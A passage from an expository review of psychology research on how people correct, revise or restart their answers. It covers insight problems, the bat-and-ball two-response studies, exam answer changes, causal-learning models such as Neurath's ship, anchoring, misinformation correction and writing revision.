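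This partly reconciles the two views. It explains how ordinary thinking can produce a new representation, and it makes a prediction that could have failed: cues to the pairing would speed people up. But nobody can list all the ways to describe a chessboard, as they could list the few legal moves for a domino. Without an account of which descriptions people will try, and in what order, any change of representation could be called a successful search after the fact, and calling it a search would rule nothing out. Kaplan and Simon avoid this problem where they specify what guides people, but their account doesn't give a complete set of alternatives, as a problem space does.

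### Feelings of getting closer

People searching step by step can often tell that they are making progress. In 1987, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate every 15 seconds how "warm", or close to a solution, they felt. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until shortly before the answer. People could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems.

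These ratings suggest that people can't use a feeling of warmth to decide whether to continue with an insight problem. They don't rule out earlier progress, since someone who has eliminated several approaches may be closer to the solution with no way of knowing it. In the nine-dot puzzle, a solver who accurately counted the connected dots would feel warm until the last line, even on a failing attempt.

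### Breaks and unconscious work

If people are stuck because a wrong idea keeps returning, a break might help, an effect psychologists call incubation. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 117 studies, Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped on average. The benefit was greater for tasks that required many ideas than for insight problems with one answer. It was also greater when people had worked longer before the break, and smaller when they did something demanding during it. For word-based insight problems, an easy task during the break helped more than rest.

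One explanation is that people keep working on the problem unconsciously. Another is that they forget the misleading approach and start over, much like the restart defined earlier. They may also come across a useful hint or recover from fatigue.

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, favour the view that people work on a problem unconsciously during a break. They cite a 2022 experiment by Caravona and Macchi in which people did worse on an insight problem if they spent the break on a crossword or Sudoku than if they did routine arithmetic. In their view, unconscious analysis requires mental resources that the harder tasks used up. But people doing routine arithmetic can also think consciously about the insight problem from time to time, which would produce the same result.

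Their own experiment approached the dispute differently. If the crucial work is unconscious, making people put their thoughts into words should interfere with it. They gave 120 students either an insight problem, moving one line in a drawing of a deer so that it looks in another direction, or a letter-arithmetic puzzle. Half worked in silence, and half had to talk aloud and explain their method:

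| Problem | Solved in silence | Solved while talking |
|---|---|---|
| Deer drawing | 57% | 13% |
| Letter arithmetic | 30% | 80% |

The reversal comes from only one problem of each type, and the deer puzzle is also the visual one. Macchi and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gilhooly and colleagues in which talking hindered people on spatial problems and helped them somewhat on verbal ones, whether or not the problems required insight. That difference could explain all the results in the table without unconscious analysis. Explaining a method also demands more than voicing thoughts as they occur, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that ordinary thinking aloud changes behaviour little.

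Other experiments on talking and insight have had mixed results. Macchi and colleagues report that Schooler and colleagues found in 1993 that talking interfered with insight, while Fleck and Weisberg found no interference in 2013. In a 2015 study by Ball and colleagues, repeating a sequence of numbers aloud improved performance on visual insight problems. This fits the idea that inner speech can keep people stuck on a wrong approach, but reducing inner speech could help without any unconscious analysis. The evidence that breaks help is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why they do.

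### Solutions that never come to mind

The players who never tried division in the Game of 24 may have failed to think of it rather than rejected it. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) studied such failures in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, using a game set in a train yard. Players earned points by pushing cargo onto targets and lost points when a train hit the cargo. They could flip a switch to turn the train.

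During practice, switching a train away from cargo was often useful, while pushing cargo in front of a train only lost points. The test then introduced two new situations in which the best move was to sacrifice less valuable cargo to save more valuable cargo. Players made the best move in 94.5 percent of attempts when it meant switching the train towards the less valuable cargo, but in only 62.5 percent when it meant pushing that cargo into the train's path.

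Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom thought of pushing, since anyone who did would have seen at once that it gave the best score. After solving one pushing problem, people were about 13 percent more likely to solve later ones, but there was no similar jump for switching problems. Time pressure also hurt performance more on pushing problems. When players had to finish within seven seconds, they solved 37 percent of the pushing problems, compared with 60 percent when they had to wait seven seconds before moving. For switching problems, the figures were 84 and 96 percent.

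A computer planner showed a similar weakness. It used a neural network trained on the practice problems to estimate which moves were promising, then simulated those moves first. The network overrated switching, so the planner simulated it early and found that it was still the best move. The network underrated pushing, so the planner often ran out of simulations before trying it. Without the network's estimates, the planner no longer had particular trouble with pushing.

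People differed from the planner here. In another experiment under time pressure, players who skipped the practice solved 16 percent of the pushing problems, about the same as the 17 percent solved by those who had practised. So players' difficulty can't have come mainly from the practice problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people bring experience from everyday life, where causing a collision is rarely a good way to prevent harm. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure that experience.

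Missing an option differs from the pruning in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, where people knew about the large loss and neglected what came after it. A player who has never thought of pushing the cargo can't go back to that option later, as someone could with a known branch they had abandoned.

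## Tests of whether people correct a first answer

Some problems bring a wrong answer to mind at once, which gives people something to correct. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

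### Asking for the answer twice

To test whether people correct such mistakes, psychologists use the two-response method. People first answer a problem under time pressure while keeping something else in mind, then answer it again with no time limit.

In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem. In one, a building's residents have 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the question is how many cats there are. The tempting answer is 40, but the correct answer is 20. People first memorised a pattern of four crosses in a grid. They then had five seconds, about the time it takes to read the problem, to pick one of four answers. After identifying the pattern, they saw the problem again and could think for as long as they liked.

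Of the 62 people, 38 gave mostly wrong first and second answers throughout. Another 10 began that way but found the solution within the first 20 problems. The remaining 14 gave a correct second answer to the first problem and mostly stayed correct.

The people who failed weren't answering at random. They also answered easier versions without the words "more than", and 97 percent of the whole group's fast answers to these were right. When people got the harder versions wrong, they nearly always chose the tempting answer rather than one of the other two wrong ones.

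### Where the right answers come from

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, effortless intuition from slow, effortful deliberation. On the older view, intuition suggests 10 cents as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and the few people who get it right do so by deliberating and overruling that intuition. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews the evidence for this view. People who answer such problems correctly tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and in some experiments people did worse when hurried or distracted. Later and larger studies often found that hurrying people made little or no difference.

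Response times alone can't show whether people correct a first answer. *Slower is not always better*, a study of the test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, found that correct answers took longer than the tempting wrong ones. People may have first thought of 10 cents and then corrected it, but they may also have thought of 5 cents straight away and taken time to check it.

The two-response method can separate these cases because it records the first answer. In the four experiments of *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys found that people were often already right when they answered in a hurry. Several later studies found that most people who were right in the end had been right at first. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) says this is true of the vast majority of correct final answers. De Neys concludes that intuition can produce answers that, on the older view, required deliberation.

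However, an average over many similar problems can hide corrections on the early ones that made later fast answers possible. Of the 14 people in the 2019 experiment who solved the first problem, only five had the right answer at the fast stage. The other nine first gave a wrong answer and corrected it, and after one or two such corrections they could solve new versions in five seconds. Most of the 10 people who found the solution later followed the same pattern. If someone corrects their answer to the first of 50 problems and gets the other 49 right immediately, 98 percent of their correct final answers were right at first, even though they discovered the method by deliberating.

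Defenders of the older view also question whether the first answers are purely intuitive. Five seconds may be enough for some deliberation, especially for someone who has met the problem before, as 26 of the 62 people said they had. Raoelison and De Neys report that leaving out those who knew the answer didn't change their conclusions. But *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, which uses the same method, acknowledges that nobody has established how short a deadline or how heavy a load rules out deliberation. To make deliberation less likely, its experiments shortened the deadline from 6 to 5.5 seconds and made the pattern harder to remember.

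Shane Frederick, who introduced the test that made the bat-and-ball problem famous, is among those who doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. Meyer and Frederick (2023) reassess the evidence in an appendix to *The formation and revision of intuitions*. The paper reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, in which people often kept the wrong intuitive answer despite attempts to make them think further. Many kept it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Checking the answer only requires noticing that a dollar minus 10 cents is 90 cents, which almost everyone can work out.

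The two sides agree that people seldom correct this mistake, but disagree about how a minority reach the right answer. The 2019 results suggest that deliberation matters most the first time someone solves the problem and much less afterwards, although that evidence comes from only 24 people.

### What makes people think again

A person has little reason to rethink an answer that seems obviously right. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. In 2011 Valerie Thompson and her colleagues had people rate this feeling after a quick first answer, then let them reconsider. When the feeling was weaker, people spent longer rethinking and were more likely to change their answer. Answers that came to mind quickly tended to feel more right.

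This makes the feeling a poor guide on problems where the wrong answer comes to mind first. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people could respond "I don't know". On a word puzzle, they did so about 25 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the answers they gave were right. On the test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, they did so only 7 percent of the time, although they were right only about 35 percent of the time.

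Some people who give the tempting answer seem to doubt it. They are often a little slower and less confident than on versions of the problem where the tempting answer is right. In the 2019 experiment, they took about 0.7 seconds longer to give their final answer at the start and 0.4 seconds longer at the end. Practice may have reduced their doubt, though the times varied greatly. In a follow-up, Raoelison (2019) told people when they were wrong. They slowed down, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, so knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough to find a better one.

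### Changing answers in an exam

Exams offer a more familiar second chance. About three quarters of students believe that changing their answers lowers their marks, but Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, argue that this is a mistake. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues explain how they checked. Coders examined the multiple-choice exams of 1,561 psychology students and found 3,291 changed answers:

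| Change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 51% |
| Right to wrong | 25% |
| Wrong to wrong | 23% |

Students gained a net total of about 850 correct answers by changing their answers, or slightly more than half a question per student. None of 33 earlier studies found that students did worse overall by doing so.

Students presumably changed the answers they doubted, and the exams can't show what would have happened if they had changed the others, so these results don't mean that students should change answers at random. A wrong first answer to the bat-and-ball problem is harder to correct partly because so few people doubt it.

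In another experiment, people answered part of a difficult admissions test. When unsure, they could mark two answers and say which had come to mind first. They were wrong more often when they stuck with the first answer than when they switched, yet they remembered the opposite. The researchers think this is because people regret changing a right answer more than failing to change a wrong one, so they remember it better. They tested this with a mock game show in which a contestant either always stuck with the first answer or always switched. Both strategies led to the same number of right answers, but viewers remembered sticking as more helpful.

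Like the people who avoided doubling back in the virtual world, students taking an exam can be reluctant to make a change that would help them. But the people in the virtual world could see that the other route was shorter, while students have to judge whether the new answer is better.

### How sure is sure enough

People who do reconsider must also decide when to stop. In one simple theory, they set a target, such as being 80 percent sure, and think until they reach it. Their final confidence should then be about the same however long they take. In practice, people are usually less confident in answers that took them longer. The theory also implies that someone who can't reach the target will never stop.

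Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, which she proposed in 2014, says that the confidence people require falls as they spend more time on a problem. They also have a time limit, after which they stop anyway. In this invented example, the required confidence starts at 90 percent and falls by 10 points every 15 seconds:

| Time spent | Confidence required | Confidence on an easy problem | Confidence on a hard problem |
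|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 80% | 85%, so the person stops | 35% |
| 30 seconds | 70% | | 45% |
| 45 seconds | 60% | | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | | 55%, so the person stops |

The person becomes steadily more confident on the hard problem but still finishes less confident than on the easy one. After 60 seconds, they also accept an answer they would have rejected after 15.

To test the model, Ackerman had people solve puzzles in which they had to find one word that formed a phrase with each of three others. They rated their confidence every 15 seconds. Their confidence generally rose as they worked, but they were less confident in their slow answers than in their fast ones. Some people were also allowed to answer "I don't know". If they had been aiming for a fixed level of confidence, they would have submitted only the answers that reached it. They gave up on the slowest problems, but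 still submitted other slow answers with low confidence.

Another explanation for low confidence in slow answers is that people notice a problem took them a long time and infer that they probably got it wrong. Ackerman replies that if people judged their confidence only by the time spent, the two would be very closely related, whereas the correlations are moderate (−0.42 in one study). This is evidence against time being the only cue, but a falling standard and doubts about slow answers could both contribute. Researchers can't observe the standard directly, so they infer it from how confident people are when they stop.

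The model more specifically predicts that the relationship between confidence and time is a curve rather than a straight line. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving* (Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov) tested this prediction on problems and in real web searches. Ackerman counts the results as support for the model.

Ackerman has since added a rule for giving up. In three experiments with 596 people, the confidence level at which people gave up stayed about the same however long they had been thinking. So over time, people may become willing to submit answers they are less confident in without becoming more willing to give up. In the 2014 data, people who gave up on some problems and answered others took an average of 44 seconds to give up and 26 seconds to submit an answer.

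In the two-response experiments too, someone who keeps their first answer after thinking for a long time may still doubt it but have lowered their standard for accepting an answer.

### Changing course after a choice

People sometimes change their minds within a fraction of a second, too quickly to work through a problem again. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, had three people judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and move a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so the person saw nothing new after that. Sometimes the hand set off towards one target and then curved round to the other, and most of these turns corrected a mistake.

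This happens because seeing and moving both take time. The movement started about 300 to 400 milliseconds after the last evidence that could affect the first choice. Dots that appeared in between came too late for that choice, but the brain was still processing them as the hand moved.

In the researchers' model, a person adds up evidence until it reaches a fixed amount, then acts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evidence for left is positive, evidence for right is negative, and the person starts moving left at +10. Evidence still being processed continues to change the total, and the person turns back only if the total falls to −2 before a deadline. If the late evidence adds up to −7, the total is +3 and the hand continues left, but if it adds up to −13, the total reaches −3 and the hand turns right. In the fitted model, the total also had to cross zero before people changed their minds.

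The researchers could test this because the dots moved partly at random. On trials where people changed their minds, the last dots they saw before moving tended to favour their final choice. This counts against the idea that people were reconsidering older evidence or had moved the wrong way by accident. Two of the participants changed their minds less when they took more time before moving. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, by van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, extends the explanation to changes in confidence.

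These people continue weighing the same evidence after acting on some of it, rather than going back to an earlier state or repairing part of an answer. Resulaj and colleagues note that their model would need additions to explain changes of mind that depend on remembering something or applying new values, as many everyday ones do.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

People may also be better at finding faults in an argument when they think it isn't theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by secretly giving people their own arguments to judge. In the second of two experiments, 174 people gave quick answers to five short logic problems. They then wrote an argument for each answer, and could change the answer as they wrote. Finally, they saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer, read another person's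 answer and argument, and decided whether to switch.

On one problem, the researchers swapped the answers. People who had been wrong saw the right answer labelled as their own, and those who had been right saw a common wrong answer labelled as their own. The answer and argument presented as another person's were the ones they had given earlier.

Writing an argument had changed few answers. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, 17 percent of people changed a wrong answer and 13 percent changed a right one, which is not a reliable difference. People who didn't notice the swap were much more critical when they judged their argument as someone else's:

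| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument overall | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

Rejecting more arguments was an improvement because people were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. In the second experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 43 to 64 percent.

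The researchers left out of these figures about half of the participants, who said they had noticed the swap. Those people were more likely to have answered correctly, so Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that the rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they missed the swap and abandoned some good arguments, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

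Another difficulty is that the swap showed people who had been wrong the right answer as if it were their own. Some may have recognised that it was better, or simply stayed with what they thought they had said. A cleaner test would show people their own argument under another name without also showing them a different answer.

### What happens between the two answers

Even when people correct themselves, the second answer seldom shows how. Someone who changes 10 cents to 5 may have revised the first answer, halving it after seeing that it made the total too high. They may have restarted by discarding it and solving an equation, or restructured the problem by realising that the dollar is the difference between the prices and not the price of the bat. The experiment would record the same two answers in each case. Raoelison and De Neys could not tell whether the people who learned to solve the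 problems were using an equation or a rule such as "take half". A person using that rule would still have to know when to apply it, because it gives wrong answers to the easier versions.

An exam paper also doesn't show why a student changed an answer. The student may have remembered a fact, noticed a misread word, or corrected a slip of the pencil.

Asking people twice may also affect how they answer. *Reasoning about climate change*, a 2023 study, told participants "You don't need to think about it" about the first answer and promised more time for the second. People may take less care when they know they can change an answer, just as the road builders planned less when they could undo their moves. The second request may also make them suspect that the first answer was wrong.

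Isler and Yilmaz (2022) point out in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* that a difference between a hurried first answer and a second answer could come from the time pressure on the first, the extra thought before the second, or both. Their experiment with 3,667 people therefore included control groups who answered only once, without a time limit. Suppose 20 percent of people are right in a hurry and 30 percent are right the second time. If 30 percent of a control group are also right, the second answers are no better than ordinary ones, and the time pressure probably made the first answers worse. If only 20 percent of the control group are right, being asked again probably helped.

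Asking people the bat-and-ball problem again can't be a very strong prompt to rethink their answers, because most people in the 2019 experiment were still making the same kind of mistake after 50 chances to reconsider it.

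## Experiments on revising a hypothesis as evidence arrives

In experiments on revising hypotheses, people see another piece of evidence before each answer, whereas people who answer the bat-and-ball problem twice learn nothing new between answers. Researchers can count how much of the previous answer people keep. These experiments provide the best laboratory evidence that people keep one complete answer in mind and edit it, although some of the results could also be explained by people discarding the answer and picking another.

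### Changing one link at a time

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model of how people learn what causes what, based on an analogy from the philosopher Otto Neurath. He compared theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, relying on the rest of the ship to keep them afloat while they replace a beam.

Participants saw three or four circles on a screen and had to work out which ones activated which. In each test, they could fix some circles on or off, leave the others free, and see which of the free ones lit up. They then drew arrows between the circles to show their best guess. Causes sometimes failed and circles sometimes lit up by themselves, so a single test was rarely enough to identify the connections.

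Three circles allow 25 different networks without loops, four allow 543, and five allow 29,281. An ideal reasoner would keep track of the probability of every network. Bramley and colleagues propose that people keep only one network, and do this after each test:

1. They add the result to the evidence they have gathered since they last changed the network.
2. They pick two circles and reconsider the link between them, which can be an arrow in either direction or no arrow. The better an option explains the recent evidence, assuming the rest of the network is right, the more likely they are to choose it.
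3. They repeat step 2 a few times, or sometimes not at all.
4. They adopt the result. If the network has changed, they forget the evidence and start collecting again.

Suppose a learner believes the only causal link is from circle X to circle Y. They switch X on, and both Y and Z light up. In one version of the task, a cause produced its effect 80 percent of the time, and a circle had a 10 percent chance of lighting up by itself. Z would light up with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 if an active circle had a link to it, and 0.1 if none did.

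If the learner reconsiders X and Z first, an arrow from X to Z gives the result a probability of 0.82. The other two options give it 0.1 each, because Z can't have caused X to light up when the learner switched X on. The chance of adding the arrow is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 80 percent.

If the learner starts with Y and Z, they will probably add an arrow from Y to Z, which already explains why Z lit up. When they next consider X and Z, adding an arrow from X to Z raises the probability of the result only from 0.82 to 0.964, and an arrow from Z to X is ruled out because it would make a loop. The chance of adding the arrow from X to Z is now 0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 0.82), or 54 percent. Two learners who see the same test can therefore end up with different networks because they considered the links in a different order.

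The model can also raise these probabilities to a power and rescale them, so that learners favour the better option more strongly. A power of 6, the median in one of the three experiments, would turn the 54 percent into 73 percent. The median participant reconsidered an average of between one and two links per test. A learner who averages 1.5 would reconsider no links after about 22 percent of tests.

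### How well the account fits

The analysis covered 370 people in three experiments. On problems with four circles, which have six possible links, participants changed an average of 1.7 links after each test. A simulated learner that picked a new network at random each time, using an ideal reasoner's probabilities, changed 2.9 links. Participants had to redraw every link without seeing their previous drawing, so they weren't simply leaving old arrows on the screen. The 79 people who scored clearly above chance in this experiment changed fewer links than the others (1.4 compared with 2.4).

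Bramley and colleagues then fitted six accounts to each person's drawings:

| Account | What the learner does after a test | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-sample | Keeps the network or, more often after a surprising result, draws a new one based on all the evidence | 102 |
| Neurath's ship | Reconsiders a few links, given the rest | 85 |
| Simple endorsement | Adds arrows from the circles they switched on to all those that lit up, and removes arrows to those that didn't | 80 |
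| Random editing | Changes a few links regardless of the evidence | 70 |
| Ideal reasoning | Favours the most probable network given all the evidence | 29 |
| Guessing | Draws any network | 4 |

The Neurath's ship model had the best total fit, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, though the simple endorsement model did better in one experiment. The win-stay, lose-sample model fitted more individuals, but its total fit was worse because it fitted the others badly.

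To check these counts, the researchers ran the same analysis on simulated learners who followed each account. It classified only 155 of the 370 simulated Neurath's ship learners correctly and classified 172 as random editors, so some of the 70 people classified as random editors may have been using the evidence. It almost never classified other simulated learners as Neurath's ship learners.

People also predicted the results of some tests beforehand. Their predictions matched the network they had just drawn slightly better than they matched an average over all possible networks. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that most people work with one network at a time. It is less clear that they edit it link by link, because in the account that fit the most people, they replace the whole network.

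### Keeping or replacing a whole hypothesis

In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) developed that account with adults and preschool children. In one experiment, red blocks activated a toy five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Participants then saw a white block that had lost its coloured cover, and guessed its colour before and after each of four tests.

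Suppose someone guesses red and the toy stays off. A red block would do this one time in six, so the person keeps the guess with probability 1/6. Otherwise they draw a new guess, using the probabilities an ideal reasoner would now give the three colours. If all three were equally likely at first, these are 1/9 for red, 3/9 for green and 5/9 for blue. The new guess can be red again, so the total chance that they still guess red is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/9, or about 26 percent.

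If a large group starts with its guesses spread evenly over the colours, this procedure leaves a ninth of the group on red, a third on green and five ninths on blue. The group matches the ideal reasoner, although each person gives one answer and is reluctant to change it. Vul (2014) describes the same pattern in tasks such as learning categories and making predictions, where average answers match the ideal but individual answers vary as if people had drawn them at random from the ideal probabilities. An average that matches the ideal therefore doesn't show that anyone weighed up all the hypotheses.

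The reluctance was clearest in a simpler experiment, where one observation ruled out 12 of 16 possible rules about which blocks light up others. Only 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults changed a first answer that fitted the observation. If they had drawn a new answer each time, the expected share who switched would have been 42 percent of the children and 62 percent of the adults. In the experiment with the white block, win-stay, lose-sample described adults well. Children's answers were closer to a new draw after every test, though neither pattern fitted them closely.

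In this report's terms, drawing a new hypothesis is a restart by someone who remembers the evidence. The account doesn't explain how people do this, which would require remembering everything they had seen and finding a good network among hundreds without examining them all.

### Where new hypotheses come from

People may generate each hypothesis by changing the one before it. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman observe that people judge nearly as well as an ideal reasoner when given a list of possible hypotheses, but make systematic mistakes when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. They propose that people move through a chain of hypotheses, spending more time on probable ones, and stop early. Because they stop early, people consider mostly hypotheses close to the first one, whose influence would disappear over a long chain.

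Suppose people are asked how likely a kitchen is to contain an object whose name begins with C. If the question mentions cups and cookers as examples, they start by thinking of likely objects and should give a higher estimate. If it mentions canoes, they start with unlikely objects and should give a lower one, even though both versions of the question cover the same objects. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both errors in a single task by varying how typical the named examples were. Their results only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and distraction.

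### Anchoring as unfinished adjustment

The same idea may explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people considered first. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65.

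Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that people start from the anchor, make a series of small adjustments, and stop when another adjustment isn't worth the time. In an invented example, the anchor is 40, the best available estimate is 100, and each adjustment covers a fifth of the remaining distance. The first adjustment removes 12 points of error, the second 9.6 and the third 7.7, so each one helps less than the last.

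| Cost of an adjustment | Cost of each point of error | Adjustments worth making | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 69 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 80 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 84 |

The person stops below 100 in every row, even though they choose the best time to stop. Lieder (2020) therefore rejects the common view that anchoring shows that people are fundamentally irrational. But the argument explains how far people move from the anchor better than why they would start from a number on a wheel.

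In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. As in the table, people adjusted less from an anchor when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. This happened both with anchors the experimenters provided and with anchors people came up with themselves.

Other psychologists doubt that people adjust from anchors an experimenter provides. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack argued that when people consider whether the answer could be 65, they remember facts that suggest a high number, and these facts shape their estimate. In a 2001 study by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, few people thinking aloud described adjusting from a number the experimenter had supplied. Most did describe adjusting from anchors they had thought of themselves. For example, Americans trying to date George Washington's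 election started from 1776.

In early studies, paying people for accuracy did little to reduce the influence of anchors provided by the experimenter. In 2010, Joseph Simmons and colleagues proposed that this was because people often don't know whether the true answer is higher or lower than the anchor, so extra effort can take them in the wrong direction. When the researchers told people which direction to adjust, payment did lead them to move their estimates further from the anchor.

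The experiments on time and error costs support the idea that people trade accuracy against time. They are weaker evidence that people adjust their estimates step by step, because someone who thinks longer also has more time to remember facts that count against the anchor.

### Corrections that people remember but don't use

People can also accept a correction but keep some conclusions that depended on the mistake. Ecker (2010) describes a 1994 experiment in which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed volatile materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction, but many still attributed the fire's intensity to the volatile materials, or expected the insurer to refuse to pay because of negligence. Ecker calls this continued influence effect robust because it has appeared with different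 stories and tests.

Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on a false report about as much when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. People may keep relying on the report partly because they remove the false detail from the story but miss the conclusions they drew from it. If that were the whole explanation, an immediate correction should work better, because people would have had less time to draw conclusions.

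They also suspected that the false report was hard to give up because it explained the fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, they tested whether false information has more influence when it plays a causal role in the story. A correction that says only that the closet was empty leaves the fire without a cause. Corrections work better when they also supply a new cause, such as evidence of arson. This fits Neurath's comparison, in which the sailors can't take out a beam without putting another in its place.

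People may also draw inferences from the correction itself. Bush, Johnson and Seifert, in *The Implications of Corrections*, ask why anyone would mention volatile materials only to deny that they were there. A reader who assumes there was a reason to mention them may not fully believe the denial.

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who were warned in advance that misinformation can keep influencing them after it is corrected relied on it less, but still relied on it to some extent.

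### The 2-4-6 task and the search for experiments

In the studies with circles, people chose tests as well as hypotheses. In 1960 Peter Wason showed how poorly chosen tests can keep people from discovering that their hypothesis is wrong. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set followed the rule, and they announced their answer when they felt sure.

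The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People typically thought of a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12. Only 6 of the 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try. Some of the others went on to announce much the same wrong rule in different words.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing examples that fit the hypothesis isn't always a mistake. If the true rule were "even numbers below 10 going up by two", then testing 8, 10, 12 would show that the hypothesis was wrong. In Wason's task, every set that fits the narrow hypothesis also fits the true rule, so these tests can never show that the hypothesis is wrong. Testing a set like 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the hypothesis, would show that it is too narrow.

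People probably also get their hypothesis from the first example. *Grounding compositional hypothesis generation in specific instances* (2018) proposes that people build hypotheses from examples they have seen, and argues that drawing them at random from all possible rules would be too inefficient. Someone who starts with 2, 4, 6 will notice that the numbers are even and evenly spaced, and may not think to drop either feature from their hypothesis.

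David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar proposed in 1988 that discovery is a search in two problem spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. *Developmental differences in scientific discovery processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) also reports their studies, in which people tried to work out what the repeat key did on a programmable toy tank. "Repeat 3" made the tank repeat the last three instructions once, but most people first thought it would make the tank carry out the whole program, or only the last instruction, three more times.

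Klahr and Dunbar divided their adult participants into theorists and experimenters. Theorists thought of the correct rule by searching their memory for other possibilities. Experimenters ran tests without any particular hypothesis until the results suggested the rule. They took about twice as long as the theorists and ran about twice as many tests.

Switching from "repeats the program" to "repeats the last instruction" is a local revision because it changes one part of the hypothesis. To reach the correct rule, people must also reinterpret the number as how many instructions are repeated, not how many times. This is closer to restructuring, and someone who makes only small changes that improve the fit might never find it.

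### An experiment to separate the accounts

Klahr and Dunbar's theory therefore conflicts less directly with Neurath's ship than the word "search" suggests, because both describe people moving from one complete hypothesis to another. Their predictions differ only once the search theory specifies whether people who reject a hypothesis move to a neighbouring one, one they held earlier, or an unrelated one.

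An experiment with the three circles could test this. Suppose a learner first draws only an arrow from X to Z, then changes to a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The experimenter then chooses results that count against the chain and support two other networks equally well. One is the learner's original network, which differs from the chain by three links. The other is new to the learner and adds an arrow from X to Z to the chain, so it differs by only one link.

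| If people | They should mostly choose |
|---|---|
| Edit the current network | The new network, one link away |
| Backtrack | The original network |
| Draw a fresh network from all the evidence | Either one, about equally often |

The two networks would have to be equally likely given the recent results alone and given all the results so far, because the accounts disagree about how much evidence people remember. The experimenter could also show half the participants their earlier drawings, which should make backtracking easier but shouldn't affect someone who only edits the current network.

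Bramley and colleagues report how many links people changed, but not how often they returned to a network they had drawn before. Their participants drew a complete network after every test, so researchers could count those returns in the existing data before running a new experiment.

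## Observations of people writing, speaking and planning

The learners who drew arrows between circles had to give a complete answer after every test, even if they wouldn't have chosen to work that way. Writers usually produce a draft without being told to, and researchers can see the changes they make to it. Speakers and people planning their day also leave records of what they began and then changed. This behaviour is more natural, but researchers have less control over it than in a puzzle, where they know the right answer and can measure how far each person is from it.

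### Planning, wording and reviewing

In older models of writing, revision was the last of three stages, after preparing and drafting. Linda Flower and John Hayes had people think aloud while they wrote, and in 1981 they published a model without fixed stages. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, a review of this research, describes its three main processes:

- planning, which includes finding ideas, organising them and setting goals
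- translating, which means putting the ideas into words
- reviewing, which means evaluating the text or the plan and changing it

A "monitor" controls when the writer moves from one process to another, and any process can interrupt another. Suppose a tenant is halfway through a sentence demanding a refund for a broken boiler when they remember that the landlord has two weeks to repair it. They decide to ask for a repair date instead, delete the half-sentence and start a new one. Reviewing has interrupted translating and led to more planning.

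Writers can review a plan as well as a text, so they can drop an argument before writing any of it. The writing researcher Stephen Witte called the unwritten version of a text a "pre-text". Writers who sort out their problems in the pre-text may have little to change on the page, as Guislain explains, so a clean first draft can be the result of a lot of revision.

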